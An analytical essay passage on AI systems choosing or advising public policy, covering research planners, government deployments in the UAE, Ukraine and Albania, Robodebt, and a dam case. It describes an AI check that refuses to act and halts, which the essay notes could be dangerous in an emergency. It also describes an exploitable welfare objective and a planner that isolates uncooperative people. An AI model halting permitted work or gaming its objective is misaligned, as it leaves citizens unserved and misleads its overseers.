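| Citizens' preferences never change | People who learn to want little, and governments that teach them to |
| Officials can compare welfare between citizens | Robbins's doubt that anyone can establish such comparisons |
| Citizens can observe and judge whole states of society | Hayek's point that no single mind has the relevant knowledge |

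A fixed population at least stops the system from raising average welfare by expelling people, but someone still has to list who belongs to it, as Bhutan's officials did.

If a school campaign against ambition led people to rate their lives more highly, a system that assumed fixed preferences would record their lives as better. Berdoz and Wattenhofer say that the assumption of fixed preferences is open to challenge, and that it isn't clear how to model changing preferences.

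The paper treats how to compare citizens' welfare as a philosophical question outside its scope, and notes that every system that relies on human feedback faces the same question. This is true, but a government can't choose a power mean without answering it.

The assumption about whole states is the least realistic. To rate an imagined society, Ada would need to know about the courts in towns she has never visited and whether the man they hanged was guilty. Berdoz and Wattenhofer list this as a practical limitation. Their model also doesn't require citizens to have any reason to report their welfare honestly, so Carla could get the noisy road moved by claiming that it makes her life unbearable.

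### Where rights can enter

Berdoz and Wattenhofer rely on a theorem that the economist Kevin Roberts published in 1980. It concerns rules for ranking states of society that meet three conditions. The rule must work whatever the citizens' welfare levels are, it must rank any two states using only the welfare levels in those two, and it must put one state above another whenever everyone is better off in it. The theorem shows that under such a rule, facts other than welfare can only break ties.

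An example shows why. Suppose officials want to put fair trials ahead of total welfare, and have to rank these states:

| State | Courts | Ada | Ben | Carla | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Fair | 5 | 6 | 7 | 18 |
| Q | Convict innocent people | 4 | 7 | 8 | 19 |
| R | Convict innocent people | 5.1 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 18.3 |
| S | Fair | 3.9 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 18.7 |

The officials rank P above Q because P has fair courts. Everyone is better off in R than in P, so they must rank R above P. Everyone is better off in Q than in S, so they must rank Q above S. They therefore rank R above S, even though R has unfair courts and lower total welfare. Their preference for fair trials has led them to favour a particular distribution of welfare. The gaps of 0.1 could be as small as we like, so fairness can affect the ranking only when the officials would be almost indifferent based on welfare alone.

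Rights can still affect the system's decisions if citizens care about them. Suppose each of a million citizens would be 0.01 points worse off for a year in a society that had framed the vagrant. That loss of 10,000 WELLBYs would outweigh the hanging's net gain of 2,160. The police chief couldn't keep the framing secret, since the model assumes that citizens can see everything. But the system would count a majority's disgust at the sect's worship in the same way.

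People can also protect rights by choosing which measures to delegate to the system. If parliament doesn't delegate the power to ban worship, the system can't ban it, even if a ban would increase welfare. This works like one of Nozick's side constraints, but only if parliament also foresees and withholds other measures that would have the same effect, such as a ruinous tax on temples.

A government could also limit how much welfare anyone may lose. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives rules for AI systems that maximise total welfare within limits on the harm to individuals or groups, and illustrates them with people's actual preferences about allocating kidneys and charitable food. Such a limit can overrule a higher total instead of just breaking ties. For example, a government might forbid any measure that leaves someone more than 2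 points below their present level. Roberts's theorem wouldn't apply, because the government would be comparing every state with today's. But a limit on welfare losses doesn't protect rights as such. It would allow the ban on the sect's worship, because the ban would lower each member's welfare by exactly 2 points.

### A rule that may refuse to act

Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that the optimal rule could serve as "a primary tool for social decisions", because it would maximise "a dubious approximation of social welfare". They propose instead using their method to check the decisions of another system, such as a language model, whose workings nobody fully understands.

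A measure passes the check only if a good future is still possible afterwards. On a scale from 0 to 10, with a discount factor of 0.95, a society's discounted total lies between 0 and 200. A government might set the floor at 100, equivalent to a lasting average of 5. The system may then take a measure only if the best total achievable afterwards, averaged over the possible outcomes, is very likely to be at least 100. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call a system that meets this condition "safe".

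The condition is weaker than the word suggests. Because the check averages over outcomes, it can approve a measure that risks disaster. A measure with a 95 per cent chance of leading to a future worth 130 and a 5 per cent chance of leading to total collapse, worth 0, averages 123.5 and passes. The check also keeps a good future possible without requiring the system to pursue it. A government could pass every year without ever training nurses, as long as it could still train them the following year.

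The check adds a safety margin to the floor to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is poor, the margin is so large that no measure passes. Suppose the best future the system can foresee has an average welfare of 7 and the floor is 5. Under Berdoz and Wattenhofer's formula, the check would block every measure if the model's estimate of an even chance could be off by more than about 0.4 percentage points, even if the system polled everyone and had unlimited computing power. This accuracy requirement is about 140 times less demanding than the one for near-optimal government in the earlier example, but few forecasts of social policy would meet it.

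When no measure passes, the system stops. Berdoz and Wattenhofer say that society will then, with high probability, still be in a state from which it can recover. That is reassuring if the decision can wait, but during an epidemic, doing nothing may be the most dangerous option. Officials would have to take over, so the country would need to keep people who still knew how to govern.

### An AI planner in a simulated economy

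Experiments with AI planners avoid much of the forecasting problem, because the researchers build the society that the planner governs. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) simulated a small grid world in which 4 or 10 workers gathered wood and stone, traded and built houses. Each house earned its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. An AI planner set the tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years, and the workers shared the revenue equally. The workers and the planner learned by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions and repeats those that score well. Each worker maximised its own utility, which rose with its coins and fell with its effort.

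The researchers gave the planner one of two objectives. The first was the workers' average utility, weighted by the inverse of income, so a point of utility counted ten times as much if it went to someone with a tenth of the income. They called this utilitarian, although utilitarians give everyone's utility equal weight. The second was the product of total income and an index of equality. It ignored effort, so a society could score highly even if its people worked to exhaustion.

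Zheng and colleagues compared the planner's results with those of a tax schedule based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax. In a simple economy where each worker made a single decision, the planner set nearly the same rates as the formula. In the world with trade, the planner outperformed the formula by 8 per cent on weighted utility and 12 per cent on equality times income with four workers, and by 2 per cent and 8.6 per cent with ten.

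Part of the difference came from effects that the formula leaves out. When the planner raised the tax on high incomes, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, and the two least skilled workers earned less, although the tax didn't apply to them. High earners also learned to bunch their income into certain years so that more of it fell into brackets with low rates. The planner still raised the most revenue.

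The rates would be hard to defend in an election. In the four-worker world, they were highest for middle incomes and lowest for the brackets just below and above, and Zheng and colleagues could not give an intuitive explanation for the schedules. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of this kind of research, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) report rates above 50 per cent at all income levels, rising to 80 per cent for people on lower incomes, and doubt that voters would accept this. Zheng and colleagues say that their results are not ready for use as real policy. Their planner governed at most ten workers, with no children, illness or politics. They trained and tested it in the same world, and a real government would have no such world to practise in.

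According to Tacchetti and colleagues, a later study applied the same framework to the Covid-19 pandemic. It combined a model of how the disease spreads with a model of unemployment during lockdowns, and produced a policy predicted to keep deaths low without reducing employment too much.

### A planner that maximises votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, trained a system to design rules for sharing money that people would vote for. This let them avoid choosing a formula for welfare.

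Four people played a game of ten rounds. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received an equal number, between 2 and 10. Each player chose how many coins to keep and how many to pay into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a sharing rule divided it among them. If the rule divides the fund equally, players get back only 0.4 coins for each coin they pay in, so everyone is tempted to contribute nothing, even though the group earns most when everyone contributes everything.

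The researchers first recorded how people played and voted, and trained neural networks to imitate them. The planner then searched for the sharing rule that won the most votes from these artificial players. Finally, new groups of people played under the planner's rule and under a rival rule, and voted on which to use for another paid game. The planner's rule won against all three rivals:

| Rival rule | How it divides the fund | Votes for the planner's rule |
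|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | In proportion to what each player paid in | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the share of their own coins that each player paid in | 54.5% |

The planner's rule was closest to the liberal egalitarian one, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. In the most unequal games, where three players had 2 coins each, it won only 47.4 per cent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, and the difference was not reliable. Tacchetti and colleagues report that the planner's rule was also more popular than the decisions of human players who took the planner's role.

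Another part of the experiment shows how much a planner depends on its model of people. Koster and colleagues trained a second planner on artificial players who maximised their own winnings. When the players' starting coins were unequal, this planner paid mainly the three poorer players and neglected the rich one. That should have won it a majority, but the rich player soon stopped contributing and everyone ended up with less. Of the 736 people who tried both planners' rules, 57.2 per cent preferred those of the planner trained on imitations of real people.

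This planner comes closer to answering the procedural objection than one that maximises a welfare formula, because people could reject its rule after experiencing it. But they could choose only between two rules that others had proposed, in a game that lasted minutes. The researchers also decided that a simple majority would settle the vote. Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom worked on the experiment, acknowledge that this risks a "tyranny of the majority" and that votes alone leave out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership.

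Related projects gave planners other aims. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner trained to recommend which members of a group should form or break links with each other. By the end of the game, people in its groups cooperated 77.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.8 per cent in groups whose links never changed. The planner achieved this partly by moving uncooperative people into small neighbourhoods, which would be alarming as a real housing policy. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner trained to maximise players' total winnings by deciding who should receive resources that they could keep or return with interest. In 2025 Tacchetti and colleagues still described the field as largely at the proof-of-concept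 stage.

### Language models as planners and citizens

More recent experiments use language models to play both the government and the people it governs. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 workers whose skills and demographic details followed American census data. Each worker was a small language model with a short biography, such as that of an entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. Another copy of the model set the tax rates after reading a record of earlier rates and their results. It could change each rate by up to 20 percentage points a year.

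The researchers set the planner's objective as the sum of each worker's utility divided by that worker's pre-tax income. They meant this to favour the poor, but the score can also rise when everyone becomes worse off. If every worker's income fell by half and their utility fell by a fifth, the score would rise by 60 per cent. The planner doesn't seem to have exploited this, since Karten and colleagues report that the total amount of work held steady.

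The planner reached 90 per cent of the best achievable score when tax years were long enough for workers to adjust, but stayed below 65 per cent when they were very short. The better result took 6,000 simulated steps, or about 47 tax years, and no electorate would accept 47 years of experiments on its taxes. It is also unclear how the planner compares with established methods, because Karten and colleagues say in their abstract that it improves on Saez's formula but in their introduction that it reaches similar welfare. *TaxAgent* (2025), another study of a language model that sets taxes, claims a better outcome than Saez's formula, with more equality and little loss of productivity.

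In one version of *LLM Economist*, the workers could vote at the end of each year to keep the planner or replace it with a challenger, and the candidates wrote platforms to persuade them. Karten and colleagues report that voting raised welfare further. But each voter's preferences were set by a biography. One simulated entrepreneur with an income of about $180,000 said he was satisfied because he kept 68 per cent of each extra dollar and his target was 65. Such voters can't raise objections that the researchers didn't think of, which are the ones a real government would most need to hear.

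Kumar and colleagues used an AI system to write rules for a simulated society instead of setting its taxes. Six agents gathered resources for two building projects, and the system revised the rules over 30 rounds to raise the researchers' weighted score. The best rules scored 0.556, compared with 0.332 for rules that a language model wrote in one attempt. Productivity reached 91 per cent and there was no conflict. One of the most effective rules required agents to hand over resources immediately. Communication between agents fell from 62.2 to 0.9 per cent of their actions.

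Every ten turns, an "Overseer" removed the agent that had contributed least, so only two of the six could survive to the end. Kumar and colleagues included survival in the score out of concern for the worst off. But no set of rules could have saved the other four agents, because the system could change how agents behaved and could not abolish the Overseer.

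## AI in existing governments and the limits proposed for it

Outside such experiments, governments have started to use AI, but for narrower tasks. By the end of 2026, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) was using it mainly to administer services, Ukraine was testing it as an adviser, and Albania had given a chatbot the title of minister but no clear part in decisions. None of the three governments is known to have let an AI system choose public measures.

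### Half a government in two years

In April 2026 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the government's sectors and services would move to agentic AI within two years. Agentic systems plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves. He says in the government's statement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, that the systems are for "autonomous execution and decision-making". The stated benefits are lower costs, higher productivity and faster services. The government will rate ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the systems, but the statement doesn't assign responsibility for the systems' mistakes.

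Officials have since described a more limited role for AI. The slogan of an August workshop on using AI in strategy and policy was "Human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). In October the minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, said that no AI agent may make a decision that could affect a person's livelihood. Officials had judged about 30 per cent of services too risky to automate, according to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026). Agents would have to deliver about five in every seven of the remaining services to reach the target of half of all services.

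In November the cabinet approved a strategy with a softer target than April's. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) describes it as moving half of government operations to "models supported by Agentic AI". A service in which a clerk reads an AI summary and then decides could meet that wording, but not April's. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, an executive at a finance company, thinks 50 per cent is achievable if it means AI-assisted services, but that problems of trust and accountability still hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

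Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* reports that the first agents work on procurement, tax auditing, customer happiness and technical support. This is mostly administration, but tax auditing shows how hard the rule about livelihoods may be to apply. If an agent only selects Ben's small firm for an audit and an official makes the final assessment, Ben might still lose weeks of work to the audit.

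The strategy also aims to halve the time that government operations take and to improve the "quality and accuracy" of the government's output by 90 per cent. The second target presumably means fewer errors, since an office that already gets 95 per cent of cases right can't become 90 per cent more accurate. Neither target measures how people's lives go. A ministry could meet both by quickly and accurately applying a harsh rule that denies people benefits.

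The government has taken some steps to catch errors. Every agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning, and people and other AI systems audit the logs. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026) describes a design guide that requires a system to get the user's approval before it acts, let the user object or correct it, and pass unusual cases to an employee. These protections are useful for someone renewing a passport, but they don't settle who compensates her if an agent wrongly refuses the renewal. Emiratis also can't vote their government out over such an error.

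### An adviser in Ukraine and a minister in Albania

Ukraine is testing an AI system that checks government decisions before ministers approve them. According to 24 Kanal's *Як штучний інтелект допомагає владі та які наслідки це матиме для держави?*, the system produces a table of who would gain from each decision, such as the state, a single company or a financial-industrial group, and rates the effect on citizens and entrepreneurs as positive, neutral or negative. The ministry of digital transformation eventually wants the prime minister and the speaker of parliament to receive a brief like this on every bill and cabinet decision.

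The system describes effects, so it has no total to maximise. The ministry insists that a human always takes the final decision because the technology can make mistakes, so the officials who approve a decree remain answerable for it. But they would have an excuse if a report had rated a harmful decree as neutral.

24 Kanal adds that AI could also draft a state budget, for instance one that achieves 2 per cent growth, keeps military spending at its present level and raises soldiers' pay. Elected politicians would still choose those aims, but many budgets could meet them. If the system proposed only one, it would in effect choose which schools or clinics to cut.

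In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed Diella, a chatbot that helped people use the state's online services, as minister of state for artificial intelligence, with a role in public procurement. A recorded speech to parliament, delivered by Diella's avatar, promised decisions free of favouritism and corruption. The declared aim was therefore honest procurement rather than welfare.

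A year later, ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reported that the government had never named a person legally responsible for Diella's decisions. The head of the public procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications barely finished. The opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who is responsible. Prosecutors suspect managers at AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. Nothing suggests that anyone used Diella for this. But the case shows the limits of an official that can't take a bribe, because people still decide what a tender requires, which documents the system receives and who maintains it.

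Diella works more like a help desk than a minister. According to a video message reproduced in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, it has handled more than 3 million interactions since January 2025 and helped issue over 160,000 official documents. Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports him saying that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand. That would leave the system with less authority than a minister usually has, but it would probably be better for bidders.

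In June 2026, Estonia's government announced a plan to give AI agents digital identities so that it could track their decisions, as Aldane reported in *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities*. An identity doesn't give an agent an objective or any new power. It could help Ada find out which agent turned down her application, but the law would still have to specify who is accountable for that agent.

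Other governments face the same gap. The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government wrote in *Governing with agentic AI* (September 2026) that AI capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to govern them. Its members, who work for several governments in the OECD's network, were giving their own views. They say that with an agentic system, a person sets the goal and the boundaries instead of directing each step. An official who used to correct mistakes along the way must foresee more of them.

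### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm automated government can do without AI. Between 2015 and 2019, the welfare agency compared the income people had reported while claiming benefits with their yearly income in tax records. It often divided the yearly figure evenly across 26 fortnights and demanded money back if people couldn't disprove the result.

Suppose Ben had no job for the first half of the year and earned A$26,000 in the second half. He claimed benefits only while he was out of work, and correctly reported no income. Averaging his income over the year puts it at A$1,000 a fortnight, even for the 13 fortnights in which he earned nothing, so he seems to have failed to report A$13,000.

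The Federal Court of Australia found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

The calculation used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. Even if better software had produced a more accurate estimate of Ben's fortnightly income, officials would still have had no right to make him disprove an estimate. The scheme's main objective was to save public money, and by that measure it looked successful for years. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging had no proper legal basis. In 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal, Terry Carney, rejected several of the debts for that reason. The government didn't appeal, and kept using the method against other people.

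A royal commission criticised ministers and senior officials by name in 2023, and a later inquiry found that twelve current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct. These findings came too late for many of the people affected, but the investigators had people to question. They might have had no one to question if a government had delegated the same decisions to a system without naming anyone responsible for it.

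### The right aims and the right to rule

Suppose a system made none of these mistakes and aimed at what citizens would want. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that it would be aligned but not necessarily legitimate. Its legitimacy also depends on who had the right to set its objectives and whether the people living under it accept its power as justified. Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense of a widespread belief that those in power exercise it rightfully.

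A system can have the right aim without legitimate authority, and the reverse is also possible. If a foreign company secretly took over a country's tax office and used a system that set the best possible rates, the system would be aligned, but few taxpayers would think the company was entitled to their money. If a popular parliament openly adopted a system that raised life satisfaction by discouraging ambition, citizens might accept the system's authority even though it had the wrong aim.

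Abiri's main evidence comes from social media. Platforms gave far more people the means to publish and organise, yet the public came to question why a few companies should set the rules for speech. Meta, which owns Facebook, responded by creating an Oversight Board that issues reasoned rulings, much as a court does. Abiri thinks such procedures can make moderation less arbitrary but can't justify Meta's power to moderate. Many critics also blamed the platforms for spreading lies and abuse, so this evidence doesn't cleanly separate objections to the companies' authority from objections to their performance.

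If legitimacy depends on acceptance, surveys should help to measure it, but the results depend heavily on the wording. In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in eleven countries how they would feel about having fewer members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to respondents' data. Among Europeans, 51 per cent were in favour. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain, while 69 per cent of respondents in Britain were against. Because the question combined two changes, anyone who wanted fewer politicians had a reason to say yes, whatever they thought of AI.

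An experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) had less favourable results. In it, 572 people judged European Union decisions made by politicians alone, by AI alone or by both together. They tended to see AI as illegitimate when it decided alone. They rated the process and results of joint decisions about as highly as those of decisions by politicians alone, but thought citizens had more influence when politicians decided alone. Both studies predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what people would accept now.

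Abiri proposes three principles for making AI's power acceptable:

- **Integration.** Institutions that people already recognise as authoritative should make the rules that AI systems follow.
- **Familiarity.** Those institutions should explain the rules and the reasons for them in forms that the public knows and trusts.
- **Contestation.** People should be able to challenge a decision before an impartial reviewer, who can correct both the decision and the rule behind it.

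The last requirement is more demanding than an ordinary right of appeal. Robodebt's victims could appeal to a tribunal, but when Carney cancelled a debt, the averaging rule stayed in place for everyone else. Rama's promise that people can check procurement by hand is a step towards contestation, provided somebody has the power to change what Diella and Gjoni do.

Abiri does not require every output to be explainable. When nobody can explain how a model reached a decision, a government could instead publish what the system is meant to do and what it will not do, send a short letter giving reasons after important decisions, and guarantee a review. This seems reasonable for a parking permit, but it is less satisfying for someone who loses her pension, because a letter can state the general rule correctly without saying why the system applied it to her.

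Abiri's principles are also easier to use for predicting acceptance than for establishing a right to rule. The state that annexed Ada's country could follow all three and win its subjects' sincere acceptance without ever giving them a vote.

### Governments that no longer need workers

Citizens have had some influence even over rulers who gave them no say, because rulers needed their work. In an essay on what government might become once machines can do human work, rosehadshar (2025), in *Good government*, fears that this influence will disappear. The argument runs roughly as follows:

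1. Governments treat citizens well partly because healthy, well-fed people produce more and pay more tax.
2. Even oppressive governments need clerks, soldiers and loyalists to carry out their orders.
3. If AI could do all of this work, governments would no longer depend on citizens for it.

So a government that served its citizens mainly out of self-interest would have less reason to go on doing so.

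Democracies already spend heavily on people who don't work. Pensioners pay relatively little tax on earnings, but they vote, and few politicians ignore them. This suggests that voting can give people influence when their labour no longer does, as long as elections continue. A ruler who wanted to cancel an election today would need thousands of officials and soldiers to cooperate, and some might refuse. If machines did those jobs, the ruler would no longer need their cooperation.

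Countries that live off oil are a rough comparison, because their governments depend less on taxing workers. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Yet the UAE, which has had large oil revenues for decades, provides generously for its citizens, though it doesn't let them choose the government. Foreigners make up most of its workforce and receive much less. So rulers may look after people whose labour they don't need while neglecting the workers they rely on.

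The essay proposes building concern for people into institutions and the AI systems that run them, so that they "intrinsically care about something like kindness". Schools and hospitals already do this to some extent by hiring people who care about children and patients. An AI system's aims might be more reliable than an official's mood, but whoever controls the system may be able to rewrite them. An objective that a ruler can edit offers little protection to citizens the ruler no longer needs. They would also need courts or a parliament with the power to prevent such changes, but could no longer rely on their usefulness as workers to secure this.

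### A village and a dam

The proposals for limiting AI's power often agree in general terms, since nearly everyone wants to protect people from a badly designed total. They differ more over a hard case. Suppose a government can build a dam only by closing a village of 400 people, who object. The dam would serve a million people downstream. In this invented example, "options" are the different goals that each person could reliably achieve:

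| | People | Life satisfaction without dam | Life satisfaction with dam | Options without dam | Options with dam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 400 | 7 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| People downstream | 1,000,000 | 7 | 7.01 | 20 | 21 |

The villagers would lose 800 WELLBYs a year and the people downstream would gain 10,000, so a system that maximised the sum would close the village.

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, would first check whether the dam pushed anyone below a minimum that applies however large the total benefit. Under this approach, which Ruan calls "constrained pluralism", a government can add up gains and losses above agreed minimums, but it can't trade away things such as basic health, agency or the ecological conditions people depend on. It must also publish separate results for different aspects of life and different groups of people, so that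 the villagers' losses aren't hidden in a single score.

Good homes, a real part in the decision and a fair share of the dam's earnings may be enough to keep all the villagers above the floors, in which case the government can build. But a floor that nobody has to leave home against their will would rule the dam out. Ruan leaves the choice of floors to a public procedure in which affected people take part, so the theory alone doesn't decide the case. Ruan also counts the flourishing of communities as well as individuals, so the villagers have a complaint even if each of them is comfortable in a new flat, because their village will no longer exist.

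Floors are harder to apply when every option breaches one. If the river drowns several people downstream each year, the government cannot protect both their lives and the villagers' homes, whether or not it builds the dam. It then has to decide which breach is worse, which is close to the kind of weighing that floors were supposed to limit.

**Power.** Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, would have an AI system increase people's ability to achieve whatever goals they might have. In the simplest case, someone who can reliably achieve any one of k goals has power equal to log₂ k. The system turns each person's power into a score of

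−2^(−power) = −1 ÷ k

and then adds the scores. Going from 1 option to 2 raises a person's score by a half, while going from 20 to 21 raises it by only about 0.002. The system therefore cares most about people with few options.

Heitzig and Potham chose this formula partly to protect a person's last choice. Cutting Ada's options from 2 to 1 would lower her score by a half, and no one who already had 2 options could gain that much, however many more they got. But the combined gains of many people can outweigh her loss. The dam would lower the villagers' scores by 0.05 each, or 20 in all, and raise the scores of people downstream by about 2,381 in total. At these figures, the gains of 8,400 people downstream would be enough to cancel the villagers' loss. Even if the villagers had only 2 options and lost one, their total loss would be 200, and the system would still favour the dam.

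The system doesn't measure which goals people actually have, so it can't improve its score by persuading the villagers to want less. This is an important advantage over maximising satisfaction. But the system also gives no special weight to the villagers' love of the valley. If the government moved them to a city where they had 25 options instead of 20, the system would count the move as a benefit to them, even if living in the village was the only option they cared about. The count also depends on how finely the designers divide up possible goals. They could change the result by listing more of the goals that only the valley makes possible.

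Two other features might slow the decision. Heitzig and Potham want the system to favour high-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one, and they designed the objective to discourage irreversible changes. Flooding a valley is hard to reverse, so the system may have a reason to wait. In what they call a cautious assessment, they suggest that aggregate human power might be a safer objective than people's utility.

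**Suffering.** Under a suffering-focused policy, the decision depends on what kind of benefit the people downstream receive. If they get slightly cheaper electricity, the dam relieves little suffering, and the villagers' grief counts for more. If the same 10,000 WELLBYs come instead from sparing 5,000 people a year from floods that would lower each person's wellbeing by 2 points, the dam prevents a much larger number of serious losses than it causes, and the government should probably build it.

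Lukas Gloor's *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016) argues for giving priority to measures that stop an AI system from causing suffering on a vast scale if it goes wrong, even if they do little to bring about the best outcome. A government that took the same attitude to the dam would pay close attention to the risk of it bursting. But it would still be willing to close the village if that prevented enough misery. The loss of the villagers' way of life would hardly count against the plan if they adapted quickly.

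Under the remaining proposal, elected control, an AI system would forecast a policy's effects, and elected people would set the aims and decide. The system could report that 400 people strongly oppose the dam and that a million would gain a little, as Ukraine's system reports who benefits from a decree. The villagers could dispute the forecast, campaign, and vote against the members who approved the plan. The UAE's rule about livelihoods would also prevent an AI agent from making the decision, since closing a village affects livelihoods, but the villagers would still be unable to vote the government out.

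Elected politicians can sacrifice a village as readily as a machine could. In 1957 the British parliament allowed Liverpool to flood Capel Celyn, a Welsh-speaking village, for a reservoir, although almost all Welsh members of parliament opposed it. The villagers had far too few votes to stop the plan, and forty-eight people lost their homes. Liverpool's council apologised in 2005, forty years after the reservoir opened.

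Elected control can be combined with the other proposals, because it concerns who decides and they concern what to aim for. A parliament could write floors into law before anyone proposed a dam, when its members did not yet know whose village it would flood. An AI system could then look for the best plan that met those floors, perhaps a smaller dam in an empty valley. But the floors would protect only what parliament had thought to list, which might not include a threatened language such as the Welsh spoken in Capel Celyn.
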